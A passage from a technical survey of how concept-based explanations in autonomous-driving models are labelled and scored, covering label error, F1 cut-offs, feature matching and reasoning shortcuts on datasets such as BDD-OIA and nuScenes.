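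A pedestrian's intention to cross is even harder to label. If the pedestrian is standing at the kerb, a constant-speed prediction puts nobody in the car's path, so the rule gives 0 even if the driver stops to let the pedestrian cross. A tester can use the pedestrian's recorded later positions instead, but the pedestrian may have stepped out only because the car stopped. The label would then partly depend on the decision it is supposed to explain.

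Right of way depends on signs, markings and local law. At a junction without lights, the tracks record which driver went second, but not whether that driver had to wait or did so out of courtesy.

Belmecheri and colleagues tried to recover causes from their graphs in both papers. In 2024 they trained classifiers to pick the pair of objects whose recent relations best fitted an action. When a car stopped at a junction in a car park, the method picked another car that was approaching. They call this a rationalisation from an external perspective, and the explanation would be equally plausible if the driver had stopped to check a phone.

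In the 2025 paper's firmer test, a neural network received the graph and had to identify the objects that DriveLM's annotators had selected as relevant. It found 63% of them, but only 17.6% of its selections were correct, for an F1 of 27%. Its accuracy was 87%. Because nearly every object in a frame is irrelevant, a version trained with an ordinary loss reached 96% accuracy while finding under 7% of the relevant objects. The low precision suggests that distance, direction and relative motion are not enough to derive a relevance label. Some of the low precision may also be due to annotators leaving out objects that mattered nearly as much as the ones they selected.

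### Labels written by models

Developers increasingly use models to produce labels that people would otherwise have to make. *Enhancing Interpretability in Autonomous Driving Models* (Peng, 2025) creates labels for a bottleneck layer by combining the outputs of vision models that locate and outline objects. This lets a developer change the list of concepts without paying for new annotation, but the labels omit any object that the vision models miss.

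When a model writes explanations as labels, it may have information that the driver did not. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computes distances, times to collision and crossing paths from tracks, much as in the worked scene. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a vision-language model, then explains the driving decision using input that includes the path the car went on to drive. Its instructions give this path priority over all other evidence. If the images or traffic signals seem to contradict the path, the model must interpret the scene so that the path makes sense.

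Suppose glare hides the traffic light and the recorded car stops. The model may then label the scene "red light" because the car stopped. A planner's "red light" unit that responds to the planner's own braking would match this label without detecting any light.

Reviewers correct unsupported labels and remove cases they can't resolve, and Huang and colleagues instruct the model to draw causes only from past and present observations. They acknowledge that hindsight can still bias an explanation, and describe a benchmark score as agreement with a verified explanation of what the car did. The dataset is also a poor source of scenes in which a pedestrian was near the road but didn't affect the car's behaviour, because Huang and colleagues kept a clip only if something unusual had changed that behaviour.

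The reviewers agreed with the model's decision labels in 84.69% of cases before correction, and with its judgements of alternative actions, such as driving on, in 76.11%. One expert checked the model's label and a second audited the result, so neither figure measures how often two people would agree if they labelled the scene independently. Both figures could also overstate the model's accuracy, since the experts saw its answer first. The final labels should be more accurate than these rates suggest, but the paper doesn't report by how much. The check also covers fewer frames than the dataset's headline figure of 247,000 annotations suggests, because that figure counts frames with spatial labels and only 57,000 frames have explanations of decisions.

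In *WorldVLM* (Englmeier, Winter and Flohr, 2026), a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, writes the labels from text about a nuScenes scene, namely instructions and DriveLM's questions and answers. Each label is an action with a justification. A smaller vision-language model learns to produce similar text from the camera image. *WorldVLM* scores this output by its similarity to the label in wording and meaning. Word overlap is a weak test of a concept, since "slow down because the light is red" and "slow down because the light is green" share six of their seven words. In one of the paper's own examples, the model's justification for slowing down is partly wrong because it cites a red light when the light is not red. Slowing down is still right because there is a truck ahead.

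A model can also grade explanations instead of writing them. In *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 judged the written reasoning of a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, from four camera images taken at one instant. The judge was to answer yes only if the description fitted the images *and* the proposed action suited the scene, so a no could mean that every concept was right but the action was wrong. According to its instructions, judges most often go wrong when assigning vehicles to lanes, one instant can't establish motion, and the car's intention is not visible. These limits matter because "following" and "yielding" depend on lanes, motion and intention. The judge could also answer "unclear", and Karnik and colleagues dropped those cases, which probably leaves the easier ones.

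Karnik and colleagues report no check by people, but they did use a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge 100 scenes. They had trained a monitor on the first judge's labels to detect wrong reasoning. The monitor caught 86.4% of the reasoning that the first judge marked wrong, and 71.2% of the reasoning that the second judge marked wrong in the 100 scenes. The difference in scenes may explain part of the drop. Another likely cause is that the monitor learned some of the first judge's biases along with the correct answers.

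### One reviewer and 200 frames

Auditing labels against the camera images gives better evidence than agreement between models. In *GridDriver*, Winter, Engel and colleagues (2026) generated explanations from boxes, maps and the car's motion, using geometric rules and sentence templates, with no text from people or language models. They trained a planner to produce such explanations and 18 indicators, including following and yielding. An independent reviewer then checked the labels against the images for 200 sampled validation frames from nuScenes and 200 from the team's own recordings.

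The labels were fully correct in 89.9% of the nuScenes frames and 90.4% of the others. The main error in nuScenes was a missed road user. The trained model's explanations were fully correct in 80.0% of the same nuScenes frames, and its main statement was correct in 87.0%. In one failure on the team's own recordings, the model gave a moving vehicle as the reason for slowing down near a dead end, although all the surrounding cars were parked.

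Winter and colleagues mention only one reviewer, so we can't tell how often a second reviewer would agree. The sample is also small, at 200 frames, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93% around the reported 89.9%. No whole number of frames out of 200 gives 89.9%, so the count probably leaves out a few frames. The result is also for whole explanations rather than for each concept. If most of the errors are missed pedestrians, the error rate for "yielding to a pedestrian" could be far above 10% even though "following" is nearly always right.

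Still, the audit shows errors in the rule-made labels that a comparison with those labels would have hidden. A team that treats the labels as the truth counts the model as wrong whenever the model mentions a pedestrian that the rule missed.

### What label error does to a score

For a concept that is either present or absent, the effect of label error is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of scenes in which the unit is really right, and e the share in which the label is wrong. The unit and the label agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

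measured agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With a = 0.95 and e = 0.10, this gives 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. A perfect unit would score 0.90. A tester who knows e can recover the accuracy with a = (measured agreement − e) / (1 − 2e), which turns 0.86 back into 0.95. But the result is sensitive to e. If the true label error is 0.07, the same score means an accuracy of 0.92. If the tester estimates e as 0.15, the formula gives an accuracy of 1.01, which is impossible, so either the estimate is too high or the errors are not independent.

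Often they are not. Let b be the share of scenes in which the unit and the label are both wrong. Then, whatever the relation between the errors,

measured agreement = a − e + 2b

When a = 0.95 and e = 0.10, the score is 0.85 if the unit and the labels are never wrong together, 0.86 if their errors are independent, and 0.95 if every error of the unit coincides with a label error. A less accurate unit can score higher. A unit that has learned to reproduce the labelling rule exactly, including its mistakes, has a true accuracy of only 0.90 but scores 1.00 because it agrees with every label.

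The labels and the tested model can share errors for ordinary reasons. A model trained on labels from a rule can learn the rule's mistakes on bends. A van can hide a pedestrian from both the annotator and the model's camera. The labelling model and the tested model may derive from the same earlier model. Labels assigned with hindsight may depend on braking that the planner can also detect.

If two annotators each give the wrong yes-or-no label in 10% of scenes, and their errors are independent, they agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of scenes. Agreement of 82% therefore suggests an error rate of about 10% each. But if both read the same misleading instructions, they can make the same mistakes and agree far more often.

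Label errors distort the scores for rare concepts more than these averages suggest. If 50 of 1,000 frames have a pedestrian in the car's path, and 2% of the labels in each class are wrong, then one of the 50 is labelled 0 and 19 of the other 950 are labelled 1. A perfect unit fires on exactly the 50 frames with a pedestrian. Its measured precision is 49/50, or 0.98, but its measured recall is only 49/68, or 0.72, so it appears to miss more than a quarter of the pedestrians. The main fault in GridDriver's nuScenes labels is missed cases, which lower precision instead. If 5 of the 50 pedestrian frames are labelled 0 and every other label is correct, the unit's recall is 1 and its precision falls to 0.90.

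A tester therefore needs separate error rates for labels of 1 and labels of 0. Two hundred random frames would contain only about ten true cases of such a concept. The tester learns more if a reviewer checks 100 frames with each label, without seeing the label or the model's output. If there is time to check more frames, the extra ones should be frames labeled 0, because finding one missed pedestrian among 100 of these is compatible with anything from about 2 to 50 missed pedestrians in the other 950 frames.

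## Scoring a model's concepts against the labels

The choices made before counting how often a concept agrees with its label can double or halve its score without any change to the model. They deserve more attention than the counting, which takes a few lines of code.

### Drives, encounters and cut-offs

A tester needs a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set used only once the settings are final. Each drive should go entirely into one set, because neighbouring nuScenes frames are half a second apart and show almost the same street. If a tester assigned 85% of the frames to training at random, about 98% of the remaining frames would have a direct neighbour in the training set, and a model could score well by memorising the street. BDD-OIA has less of this problem because models usually receive only the last frame of each clip, but a tester should still check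 that clips from the same video are all in the same set.

Repeated frames also make a test set look larger than it is. A cyclist who stays in view for 10 seconds appears in 20 annotated frames, so 200 frames with a cyclist may show only 10 cyclists. If the model misses one of them in every frame, its recall drops by a tenth. Reporting the number of encounters beside the number of frames helps, and so does computing confidence intervals by resampling whole drives.

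The next choice is the cut-off above which a concept counts as present. Hosseini Azad and colleagues use 0.5 for every reason, which is common but too high for most rare concepts. To see why, write F1 as

F1 = 2 × correct detections / (detections + true cases)

If the model's outputs are accurate probabilities, the best cut-off for a concept is half of the highest F1 it can reach. Lowering the cut-off to flag one more frame, which has probability p of containing the concept, adds 2p on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises if 2p is greater than the current F1. For a concept that can reach an F1 of at most 0.3, the best cut-off is 0.15, and a cut-off of 0.5 may flag no frames.

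A model's outputs are often inaccurate as probabilities, so the tester tries a range of cut-offs on the validation drives, keeps the best one for each concept, and applies it unchanged to the test drives. Picking the cut-off on the test drives would inflate the score. For very rare concepts, the validation set may be too small to choose a cut-off reliably. A BDD-OIA reason with 150 clips has about 15 in the validation set, and the best cut-off for 15 cases depends heavily on chance. One cut-off shared by all the rare reasons is then safer. Another option is to report average precision, which summarises precision over all cut-offs.

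F1 also gives a missed cyclist the same weight as a false alarm. A tester who considers a miss worse can choose the cut-off that gives a recall of 0.95 on the validation drives, then report precision and recall on the test drives.

### A cyclist in one frame out of fifty

Take a test set of 10,000 frames, of which 200 contain a nearby cyclist. The model flags 600 frames and is right about 150 of them. (These numbers are invented.)

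| | Label: cyclist | Label: no cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags a cyclist | 150 | 450 |
| Model flags nothing | 50 | 9,350 |

Precision is 150/600, or 25%, and recall is 150/200, or 75%. F1 is 2 × 150 / (600 + 200) = 0.375. Accuracy is (150 + 9,350)/10,000, or 95%. A model that always output "no" would have 98% accuracy but never detect a cyclist.

The F1 of 0.375 is far better than guessing, though it looks poor. If the model flagged every frame, it would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.02 and an F1 of 0.04. This always-yes score is a useful baseline because it depends only on how common the concept is. For a concept present in a share π of the frames, it equals 2π/(1 + π).

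The same dependence makes F1 hard to compare between datasets. Suppose the model is tested in a city where 2,000 of 10,000 frames contain a cyclist. It still detects 75% of them and raises a false alarm in 4.6% of the other frames. That gives 1,500 correct detections and 367 false alarms, so its precision is 80% and its F1 is 0.78. F1 has doubled even though the model detects cyclists no better than before.

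Published results show the same effect. The model of Hosseini Azad and colleagues has an F1 of 0.528 for "road is clear" on BDD-OIA and 0.720 on nu-AR, the small nuScenes set labeled with the same reasons. By their counts, 15% of BDD-OIA images and 50% of nu-AR images have this label, so always answering yes would score 0.27 on BDD-OIA and 0.66 on nu-AR. The model beats that baseline by 0.26 on BDD-OIA and by 0.06 on nu-AR. Comparing only the F1 scores would therefore make the concept seem to work better on nu-AR.

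### What the average leaves out

The tester can average the concepts' scores, which gives every concept the same weight. The tester can also add up the counts for all concepts and compute a single F1 from the totals, but then frequent concepts dominate the result.

Suppose the model also has a "red light" concept. The light is red in 3,000 of the 10,000 frames, and the model flags 3,000 frames, 2,700 of them correctly. The second row below shows what happens if the developer switches the cyclist concept off.

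| | Cyclist F1 | Red light F1 | Mean over concepts | Pooled F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both concepts active | 0.375 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Cyclist concept switched off | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.87 |

The pooled F1 score rises when the model stops detecting cyclists, because the 450 false alarms lower the score more than the 150 correct detections raise it. Tuning the model on pooled F1 would therefore favor removing the cyclist concept.

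BDD-OIA papers usually report two F1 scores for actions and two for reasons. The first, mF1, is the mean of the F1 scores for the four actions or the 21 reasons. The second, the overall F1 or F1_all, is probably computed within each image and then averaged over images, as Hosseini Azad and colleagues do for a similar score. Xu and colleagues define it only as an average of F1 over all the predictions, which can't mean single yes-or-no decisions because F1 needs a set of them. If an image has the labels "red light" and "pedestrian" and the model predicts only "red light", the image's precision is 1, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67. Averaging over images gives most of the weight to frequent concepts, as pooling all the decisions into one F1 would, though the two methods aren't identical.

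Papers can use the same name for scores they calculate differently. Dong and colleagues report a mean reason F1 of 0.644 and an overall F1 of 0.525 for their best model, although the mean is lower than the overall score for the other models discussed here. One of their weaker models has a mean of 0.482 and an overall F1 of 0.047. That gap is hard to explain if both scores measure only the detection of reasons that are present, but it fits well if the mean also includes the F1 for correctly reporting that a reason is absent. A model that answered "no" to all 21 reasons on every image would then get a mean of about 0.47. If this is the explanation, the 0.644 isn't comparable with the 0.208 that Dong and colleagues list above it for the 2020 model.

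Scoring also needs a rule for concepts that have no test cases. Two of the 21 reasons never occur in nu-AR, and Hosseini Azad and colleagues score each as zero, which gives a mean of 0.347. Leaving those two out would raise the mean to 0.383. That increase is almost as large as the 0.039 gap between their model and NLE-DM, the model they compare it with.

### Actions and reasons side by side

The table gives mean and overall F1 on BDD-OIA. The first row is calculated from the label counts, assuming the test set has about the same frequencies as the whole dataset.

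| Model | Actions, mean | Actions, overall | Reasons, mean | Reasons, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to everything | 0.55 | about 0.55 | 0.20 | about 0.2 |
| ResNet baseline, 2020 | 0.392 | 0.601 | 0.180 | 0.331 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2020 | 0.718 | 0.734 | 0.208 | 0.422 |
| Plain concept bottleneck, 2022 | 0.610 | 0.661 | 0.292 | 0.412 |
| CBM-AUC, 2022 | 0.658 | 0.704 | 0.342 | 0.522 |
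| NLE-DM, 2023 | 0.723 | 0.733 | 0.312 | 0.517 |
| Driver-attention model, 2024 | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.267 | 0.538 |
| 2025 model, last frame | 0.738 | 0.750 | – | – |
| 2025 model, video | 0.748 | 0.762 | – | – |
| Hosseini Azad and colleagues, 2026 | 0.707 | 0.710 | 0.384 | 0.551 |

The original model chooses actions fairly well, but its mean reason score of 0.208 is barely above the 0.20 baseline from answering "yes" to every reason. Its overall reason score is about twice the baseline, so it has learned the common reasons. A fixed cut-off may explain much of the low mean, since a rare reason whose output never reaches the cut-off counts as zero in the mean.

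Xu and colleagues found that training their model to predict reasons also improved its action predictions. The overall action score was 0.675 when the training loss left out the reasons and 0.734 when it weighted reasons and actions equally. The gain was largest for the left and right actions. Hosseini Azad and colleagues found no such gain in 2026, with scores of 0.713 for actions alone and 0.710 with reasons. Xu and colleagues' model picks out up to ten objects and combines them with features of the whole scene. With the scene features alone, it scored 0.419 overall on the reasons, against 0.422 for the full model. The layout and general look of a street seem to be enough to predict most of the reasons that the model gets right.

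In Hosseini Azad and colleagues' comparison of nine models, the 2026 model has the best reason scores. Doubling the weight of the reasons in training raised its scores slightly, to 0.387 for the mean and 0.563 overall. But the network uses its predicted action probabilities to predict the reasons, so its prediction of "red light" depends partly on the probability it gave to stopping. When the researchers supplied the *correct* actions instead, the overall reason score rose to 0.607. Evidently, the annotator's choice of action makes the annotator's reason easier to predict, even with no better view of the street.

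No individual reason scores close to the mean of 0.384. By Hosseini Azad and colleagues' counts, the twelve reasons with more than 1,500 labels each all score above 0.5, and the other nine, with fewer than 900 each, all score below 0.3. "Traffic light" scores highest at 0.795, "obstacle: person" scores 0.509, "obstacle: rider" scores 0.114, and three reasons with about 150 to 160 labels each score zero. The published tables disagree about which count belongs to which reason, so the names are less certain than the overall pattern. A zero means that the model correctly detected none of the 30 or so test cases for that reason at a cut-off of 0.5, though a lower cut-off might find some.

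Hosseini Azad and colleagues also propose a joint F1, which gives credit only when a compatible action and reason are both correct. Their model scores 0.487 overall, compared with 0.462 for NLE-DM. An image can receive partial credit. If the model finds one of two correct pairs and adds no false ones, the image contributes 0.67. The score therefore isn't the percentage of cases in which the model makes the correct decision for the correct reason, although Hosseini Azad and colleagues interpret it that way (48.73%).

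### A paper that scores only the actions

In *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2025) achieve the best action scores in the table but don't score the 21 reasons. They consider the reason labels too vague and sometimes wrong, and show an image labelled "traffic light is green" in which no traffic light is visible. Instead of using these labels, they asked the vision-language model GPT-4V which objects in the last frame matter for driving and what each is doing. Their network combines GPT-4V's answers with objects that a detector finds in the image, and learns only from the action labels.

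For each decision, the network can display the objects and the sentence that contributed most. In one example, it picks a pedestrian in front of the car, with a matching sentence, as the reason for stopping. Hu and colleagues present such examples but don't measure how often the selected object or sentence is right, so their paper supports a claim about the decisions but leaves the accuracy of the explanations untested. Their comparison table also gives only action scores for the earlier model InAction (a mean of 0.694 for its better version).

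Hu and colleagues also tested five vision-language models without any training on BDD-OIA. The mean action scores ranged from 0.241 to 0.558, and they conclude that such models have a limited ability to make driving decisions. Only the largest model, with 40 billion parameters, beat the always-yes baseline of 0.55. But all five were open models from around 2024, so their scores don't indicate how well the far stronger models of 2026 would do.

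### CBM-AUC and the value of unlabelled units

CBM-AUC is the model that Sawada and Nakamura built by adding unlabelled concepts to a bottleneck. On BDD-OIA its concept layer has 30 units. Of these, 21 learn from the reason labels, and nine are free to represent anything that helps. For each image the model keeps the seven largest of the nine free values and sets the other two to zero. It then computes the score of an action as a weighted sum over all the units:

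score = θ₁(x)c₁(x) + θ₂(x)c₂(x) + … + θ₃₀(x)c₃₀(x)

Here cᵢ(x) is the value of unit i for image x, and θᵢ(x) is its weight, which a second network computes from the same image. A person can therefore read off how much each unit contributed to a particular decision. But information about the image also reaches the action through the weights, so the model is not a strict bottleneck even if all 30 concept values are correct.

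CBM-AUC adds nine unlabelled units to a plain bottleneck. This raised the mean action score from 0.610 to 0.658 and the mean concept score from 0.292 to 0.342. Sawada and Nakamura suggest that the labelled concepts improved because the extra units let the model keep unlabelled information separate from them. A version with only unlabelled units scored much lower, at 0.539 for actions and 0.098 for concepts.

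Changing the network that processes the image affected the mean concept score more than adding the extra units did. CBM-AUC normally uses Faster R-CNN, an object detector trained on road scenes from BDD100K. When Sawada and Nakamura replaced it with Inception-v3, a general image classifier, the score fell from 0.342 to 0.16. They don't report the spread over repeated training runs for BDD-OIA, so it's uncertain how much of the smaller gain from the extra units, from 0.292 to 0.342, would recur if the models were retrained.

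CBM-AUC has better reason scores than the original model but worse action scores. Sawada and Nakamura warn against comparing the two directly, because the original predicts reasons alongside the action, while theirs uses the predicted reasons to compute the action. A bottleneck model can also get the action wrong either because it predicted the wrong concepts or because it computed the wrong action from correct ones, and the action score doesn't separate these errors.

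*A Concept-Based Explainable AI Approach to Action Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Iorio, 2025), a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, uses one network to detect the agents, actions and locations labeled in the ROAD dataset and a second to predict the car's action from them. Iorio scores each step separately, giving accuracy and F1 with standard deviations. Iorio also tests the second network on concepts taken from the annotations, which shows the errors that better detection wouldn't fix.

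### Concepts from sentences

Some concepts had no labels during training, so the tester first has to match them to labels. The main driving example is *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, which computes its concept values by measuring how similar an image is to each of a set of sentences. Echterhoff and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for traffic scenarios, first in general and then on topics such as weather, lane changes and city driving. They added the nuScenes scene descriptions and removed duplicates by hand, which left 643 sentences and therefore 643 values per frame. A transformer, a network that can relate the frames of a sequence to one another, uses these values and the car's recent motion to predict the steering angle and the distance to the vehicle ahead.

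Most of the paper's measurements concern the two predictions. On highway recordings from the Comma2k19 dataset, the mean distance error was 0.97 m with all 643 concepts and 0.22 m with 100 drawn at random. On nuScenes, it was 0.02 m with 48 random concepts and 4.01 m with 300. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that many of the sentences are nearly the same and that some describe details too small to see in a 224 × 224 pixel image. That may explain part of the pattern, but the error varies so much between random selections that chance probably plays a big role too. Since the network also receives past distances, a small distance error is weak evidence that the concepts are correct.

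For a direct check, Echterhoff and colleagues showed crowdworkers 50 short videos from each dataset with the three concepts that ranked highest most often. By majority vote, at least one of the three was correct in 94% of the nuScenes videos and 90% of the Comma2k19 ones. This is a lenient standard, as two of the three can be wrong. The individual ratings are more informative:

| Correct concepts out of three | nuScenes | Comma2k19 |
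|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 15% |
| One | 30% | 32% |
| Two | 38% | 34% |
| Three | 23% | 19% |

These shares imply that about 58% of the displayed concepts were correct on nuScenes and 52% on Comma2k19. These figures are a kind of precision, with no matching recall figure because the workers judged the concepts they saw and didn't list what was missing. For example, if a video showed a pedestrian on the crossing and the three concepts were "city street", "clear sky" and "parked cars", all three could be correct even though none mentioned the pedestrian.

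Echterhoff and colleagues also compared the top three concepts with the nuScenes scene descriptions by looking for shared content words. They report that the concepts correctly explained 81% of the scenes. Shared words are a loose criterion, since "pedestrian waiting" and "pedestrian crossing" both contain "pedestrian" but describe different situations. Some of the 643 concept sentences also came from nuScenes descriptions, which makes overlap more likely.

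The paper doesn't report precision and recall for individual concepts. It leaves interventions to future work, so it's unknown whether lowering the value for "a pedestrian crossing" would change the predicted distance. The analysis of how the network's attention follows events on the road covers only three scenes. The paper splits the data into 85% training, 5% validation and 10% test, but doesn't say whether it keeps each drive within one set. The Comma2k19 sequences are one minute long but come from continuous drives of 3 to 13 minutes, so consecutive minutes of one commute could be in different sets.

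Scene labels could fill the first gap. To score "pedestrian on the crossing", a tester would collect all the sentences that describe it, such as "a pedestrian crossing" and "a pedestrian crossing crosswalk", and take the highest similarity among them. The tester would then choose a cut-off for this value on the validation drives and compute an F1 score on the test drives. The cut-off is necessary because ranking, as in the crowdworker check, always selects three concepts, even for an empty road at night that none of the 643 sentences describes.

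### Matching discovered features to labels

Features from a sparse autoencoder come without a written description. Suppose an autoencoder has produced 1,024 features from a planner's internal activity, and a tester wants to know whether one of them represents "nearby cyclist". The natural method is to compare the label with every feature and keep the best match.

Sawada and Nakamura used a measure of this kind on bird photographs, where concepts are properties such as wing colour:

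r̄² = (1/k) Σⱼ maxᵢ r²(cⱼ, ĉᵢ)

The score r̄² is the highest squared correlation between each labelled concept cⱼ and any unit ĉᵢ, averaged over the k concepts. When the labels for some concepts were removed and the model was given the same number of free units instead, its decisions got only slightly worse, but r̄² fell about as much as in a model without free units. The free units apparently encoded other information that was nearly as useful, so a model can perform well without having a feature that matches each label.

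The maximum in the formula inflates the score when there are many features and few independent cases. Suppose there are 100 drives, 10 of which contain a cyclist, and 1,024 features unrelated to cyclists, each active in 10 drives chosen at random. On average, a feature is active in one of the 10 cyclist drives, which gives a precision, recall and F1 of 0.1. But a given feature has a 0.8% probability of being active in at least four of them, so we can expect about eight such features among the 1,024. The best feature is almost certain to have an F1 of at least 0.4, and about half the time it has at least 0.5. A tester who looked only at that feature would believe that the planner had a rough cyclist detector.

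Using every frame instead of one value per drive wouldn't solve this. Frames from the same drive are so alike that 10,000 frames from 100 drives may contain little more evidence than one value from each drive. Trying several cut-offs for each feature makes the problem worse, because each cut-off gives the feature another chance to match a label by accident.

To avoid this, the tester searches for the best feature and its cut-off on one set of drives, records both, and computes F1 once on drives not used in the search. In the example, the chosen feature's expected F1 falls back to 0.1 on 100 new drives, whereas a feature that really responds to cyclists would keep most of its score. An F1 of 0.4 on the new drives is good evidence for the chosen feature, since a single random feature reaches that score only 0.8% of the time. But when features are matched to 21 labels, the chance that at least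 one randomly matched feature reaches 0.4 is about 16%, so the tester should require a higher score or repeat the check on a third set. The autoencoder must not have been trained on the new drives either, because it may have learned features for particular streets.

A shuffling test shows how high an F1 score to require. The tester randomly swaps the cyclist labels between drives, reruns the entire search, and records the best F1. Doing this a few hundred times shows the range of best scores the search produces by chance. Unlike the calculation above, this test accounts for similarity between features.

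A planner can have a concept even when the best single feature for it scores low. One feature might respond to cyclists on the left and another to cyclists on the right. Each would have high precision and about half the recall, and together they might cover nearly every case. A tester can look for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of all the features. Sawada and Nakamura used one on the bird photographs to score a model whose units had no assigned meaning. But a probe with 1,024 weights can fit ten cyclist drives perfectly by chance, so testing on held-out drives is even more important for a probe than for a single feature. If the probe predicts the label well on those drives, the layer contains information about cyclists, even though no single feature can be labeled "cyclist".

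## How a model can choose the right action from wrong concepts

A driving model can learn badly wrong concepts even when the traffic rule and the actions are both correct. Suppose a developer has action labels but no concept labels. The developer writes down the rule, places it after the concept layer, and trains the network until the actions come out right, but the concepts can still be wrong. For a simple rule, we can count the wrong sets of concepts that still give perfect actions.

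Researchers call this type of model a neuro-symbolic predictor. A neural network predicts the concepts, and a logical rule written by a person computes the decision from them. The predictor is a concept bottleneck model whose second part, f, stays fixed during training.

### Maps from true to predicted concepts

Let c be the true concept values in a scene and ĉ the values that the network predicts. A map α assigns a predicted combination to each true one. The network has learned a reasoning shortcut if α changes at least one combination and yet

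f(α(c)) = f(c) for every combination c in the training data.

This condition comes from Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. They define a shortcut as a concept predictor that fits the training actions as well as any model can, although its concepts differ from the true ones. A model that sometimes misses a pedestrian and drives on is making an ordinary error, which more training may correct. A model with a shortcut already has the best possible fit, so the action labels give it no reason to change. (Leakage is a different fault.)

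The theory assumes that each image determines its true concepts and that each combination of concepts determines one action. In their overview of the field, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) consider both assumptions true of BDD-OIA. The first is doubtful, because models usually receive only the last frame of each labelled clip. The counts below are therefore exact for an idealised crossing but only a guide for real recordings.

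### Twenty-seven ways to stop correctly

Suppose the rule is "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian on the crossing, and otherwise drive on". Two concepts give four possible scenes:

| True scene | Correct action | Predictions that give this action |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Drive on | 1: neither |
| Red light only | Stop | 3: red light only, pedestrian only, or both |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | 3: the same three |
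| Both | Stop | 3: the same three |

The network can map each scene independently, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps give the correct action in every scene. One is the intended map and the other 26 are shortcuts. In general, M combinations that lead to the same action contribute a factor of M^M, as the 2026 overview explains.

Collecting more recordings wouldn't reduce this number, since the count already assumes that all four scenes occur in training. Missing scenes make it larger. If no training frame shows a red light and a pedestrian together, the network can predict any of the four concept combinations for that scene, and 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 maps fit the training data. Nine of these would make the car drive on when both are present. The number also grows quickly with more concepts. Suppose "green light" is a third concept that the rule ignores, and all eight combinations occur in the data. The car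 should stop in six of them and drive on in two, so 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624 maps fit.

The count falls to one if the network computes each concept only from its own object, for example "red light" from an image crop of the traffic light and "pedestrian" from a crop of the crossing. In the scene with no red light and no pedestrian, both units must output 0, or the car would stop. In the scene with only a red light, the "pedestrian" unit still receives a crop of an empty crossing and outputs 0, so the "red light" unit must output 1 to make the car stop. For the same reason, the "pedestrian" unit must output 1 in the scene with only a pedestrian.

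This argument holds only if the training data include scenes in which each cause appears alone. If pedestrians in the data cross only at red lights, a "pedestrian" unit that always outputs 0 also fits perfectly.

### A thousand stops

Suppose a test set has 1,000 frames in which the car should stop. A red light is the only cause in 500 of them, a pedestrian is the only cause in 400, and 100 have both. A model predicts "red light" and no pedestrian in every frame. (These numbers are invented.)

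| | Predicted: red light only | Predicted: pedestrian only | Predicted: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: red light only | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| True: pedestrian only | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| True: both | 100 | 0 | 0 |

All 1,000 actions are correct. The light is really red in 600 of the frames, so "red light" has a precision of 60% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.75. "Pedestrian" has a recall of zero, because the model misses all 500 pedestrians.

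A model that swaps the two names also stops every time, but its "red light" unit fires in the 500 frames with a pedestrian, only 100 of which have a red light. The unit has a precision of 20% and a recall of 17%.

The first model's explanation for stopping would be false in 400 frames, where it predicts a red light that isn't there. The error becomes dangerous if a developer reuses the concepts with another rule. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues gave the example of an autonomous ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency. With the first model's concepts, this ambulance would drive on in all 1,000 frames, including the 500 with a pedestrian.

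Formal verification, which uses logic to prove that a system has a given property, doesn't help if it relies on the same concepts. A proof that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is 1 would succeed because the rule guarantees it, even though the unit never outputs 1.

### Measuring concept collapse

In the table above, every frame falls into one column, because the model has merged three different scenes into one prediction. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, which introduces a set of tests called rsbench, measures this merging as concept collapse:

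collapse = 1 − p/m

Here m is the number of combinations in the confusion table, and p is how many of them the model predicts at least once. If the test also includes frames in which the car should drive on, m is 4. The model predicts only "neither" and "red light only", so p is 2 and the collapse is 0.5.

A model with correct concepts has a collapse of 0, but so does the model that swaps the two names, since it uses all four combinations. A low collapse therefore doesn't show that the concepts are right, though a high one suggests that some are wrong. The measure is also sensitive to stray predictions. If the first model predicted "pedestrian only" in a single frame, p would rise to 3 and the collapse would halve to 0.25. With 21 concepts there are more than two million possible combinations, and a test set contains few of them, so m must count only those that occur.

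### What happened on BDD-OIA

The 2023 experiments used DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic system that treats each concept as a probability. To get the probability of an action, it adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to that action under the rule. Marconato and colleagues gave it traffic rules for BDD-OIA's four actions and 21 concepts and trained it in several ways. The table shows mean F1 in percent:

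| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels, with a term that favours even use of concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Action and concept labels, with the same term | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only, with the rule added afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| CBM-AUC, for comparison | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Without concept labels, the model chooses actions well but predicts concepts poorly. Some of the low concept score reflects how hard the concepts are to see, because even a model trained on concept labels scores only about 60. The gap of about 21 points between the two models is better evidence of shortcuts than the low score itself.

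These 2023 concept scores aren't comparable with those of Sawada and Nakamura, who reported a mean of 0.342 for CBM-AUC, against 62.1% here. The 2023 scores probably include the F1 for absent concepts, as those of Dong and colleagues seem to. If so, the model trained on actions alone does worse than one that predicts that every concept is absent, which would score about 47%.

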